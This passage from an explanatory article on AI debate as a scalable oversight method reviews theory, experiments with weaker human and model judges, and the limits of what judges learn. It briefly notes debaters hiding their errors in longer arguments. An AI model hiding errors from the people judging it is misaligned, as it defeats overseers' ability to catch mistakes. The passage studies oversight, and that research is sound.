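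Bob's work also grows very fast with the number of smaller claims in each round. Ten claims multiply his work by more than a billion, so each round can use only a few. The guarantee is that correct answers earn more reward on average in training over many questions. It does not cover the judge's verdict in any one debate. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability. Nobody yet knows how many real arguments satisfy the corrected definition.

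### Experiments with people and weaker models as judges

Experiments use judges who know less than the debaters, to imitate people supervising a more capable AI system. Many experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI system argues for an answer and nobody argues against it.

In a 2024 study, Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a passage that the judge could not see, and debate helped. Kenton and colleagues (2024) also tested mathematics, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and the gains over consultancy were smaller. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) that some of the benefit in studies with a hidden passage seems to come from the debaters quoting the evidence.

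Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution and, in a separate role, criticised it. The weaker model received the problem and the solution, and judged whether the solution was correct.

In three of the five pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a 0-to-100 scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, debate had no measurable effect. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so almost all of the benefit came from a single critique.

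*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as supersonic aircraft. Judges chose between two statements, read arguments from two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so a full-length debate takes about two and a half minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed.

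| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

Both debate results for people are statistically significant, but the individual judges were still wrong more than two times in five, when guessing would be wrong half the time. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant. Results for the model judges were mixed, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not significant at the usual threshold.

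These experiments test short arguments about a single answer, so they give little evidence about whether debate can reveal one mistake in a million steps, or whether debaters in longer arguments would hide their errors as Barnes and Christiano's did.

### What the judge learns from one step

Where its conditions hold, debate lets a person check a result without reading all the reasoning behind it, but it does much less to help them understand that reasoning. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long. The debate comes down to a single inference in category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. The debaters agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. The remaining question is whether it follows that the free functor is unique. Someone who knows none of these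 terms can see that it does, and pick the winner, without learning what the proof is about.

In his talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, the AI researcher Sam Bowman hoped that debate would end with a person who fully understands why an answer is correct. This seems possible for a question that depends on a few facts, such as the one about the passport. After 20 rounds of halving, however, the judge knows that one addition was wrong but could not explain the rest of the computation.

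Debate can help people intervene only if the debaters and the judge finish before the deadline. The 2023 protocol uses human judges only during training; once the systems are in use, people accept Alice's answer unless Bob objects. An operator could set the system to halt the action automatically whenever Bob objects, and have a person settle the dispute afterwards.
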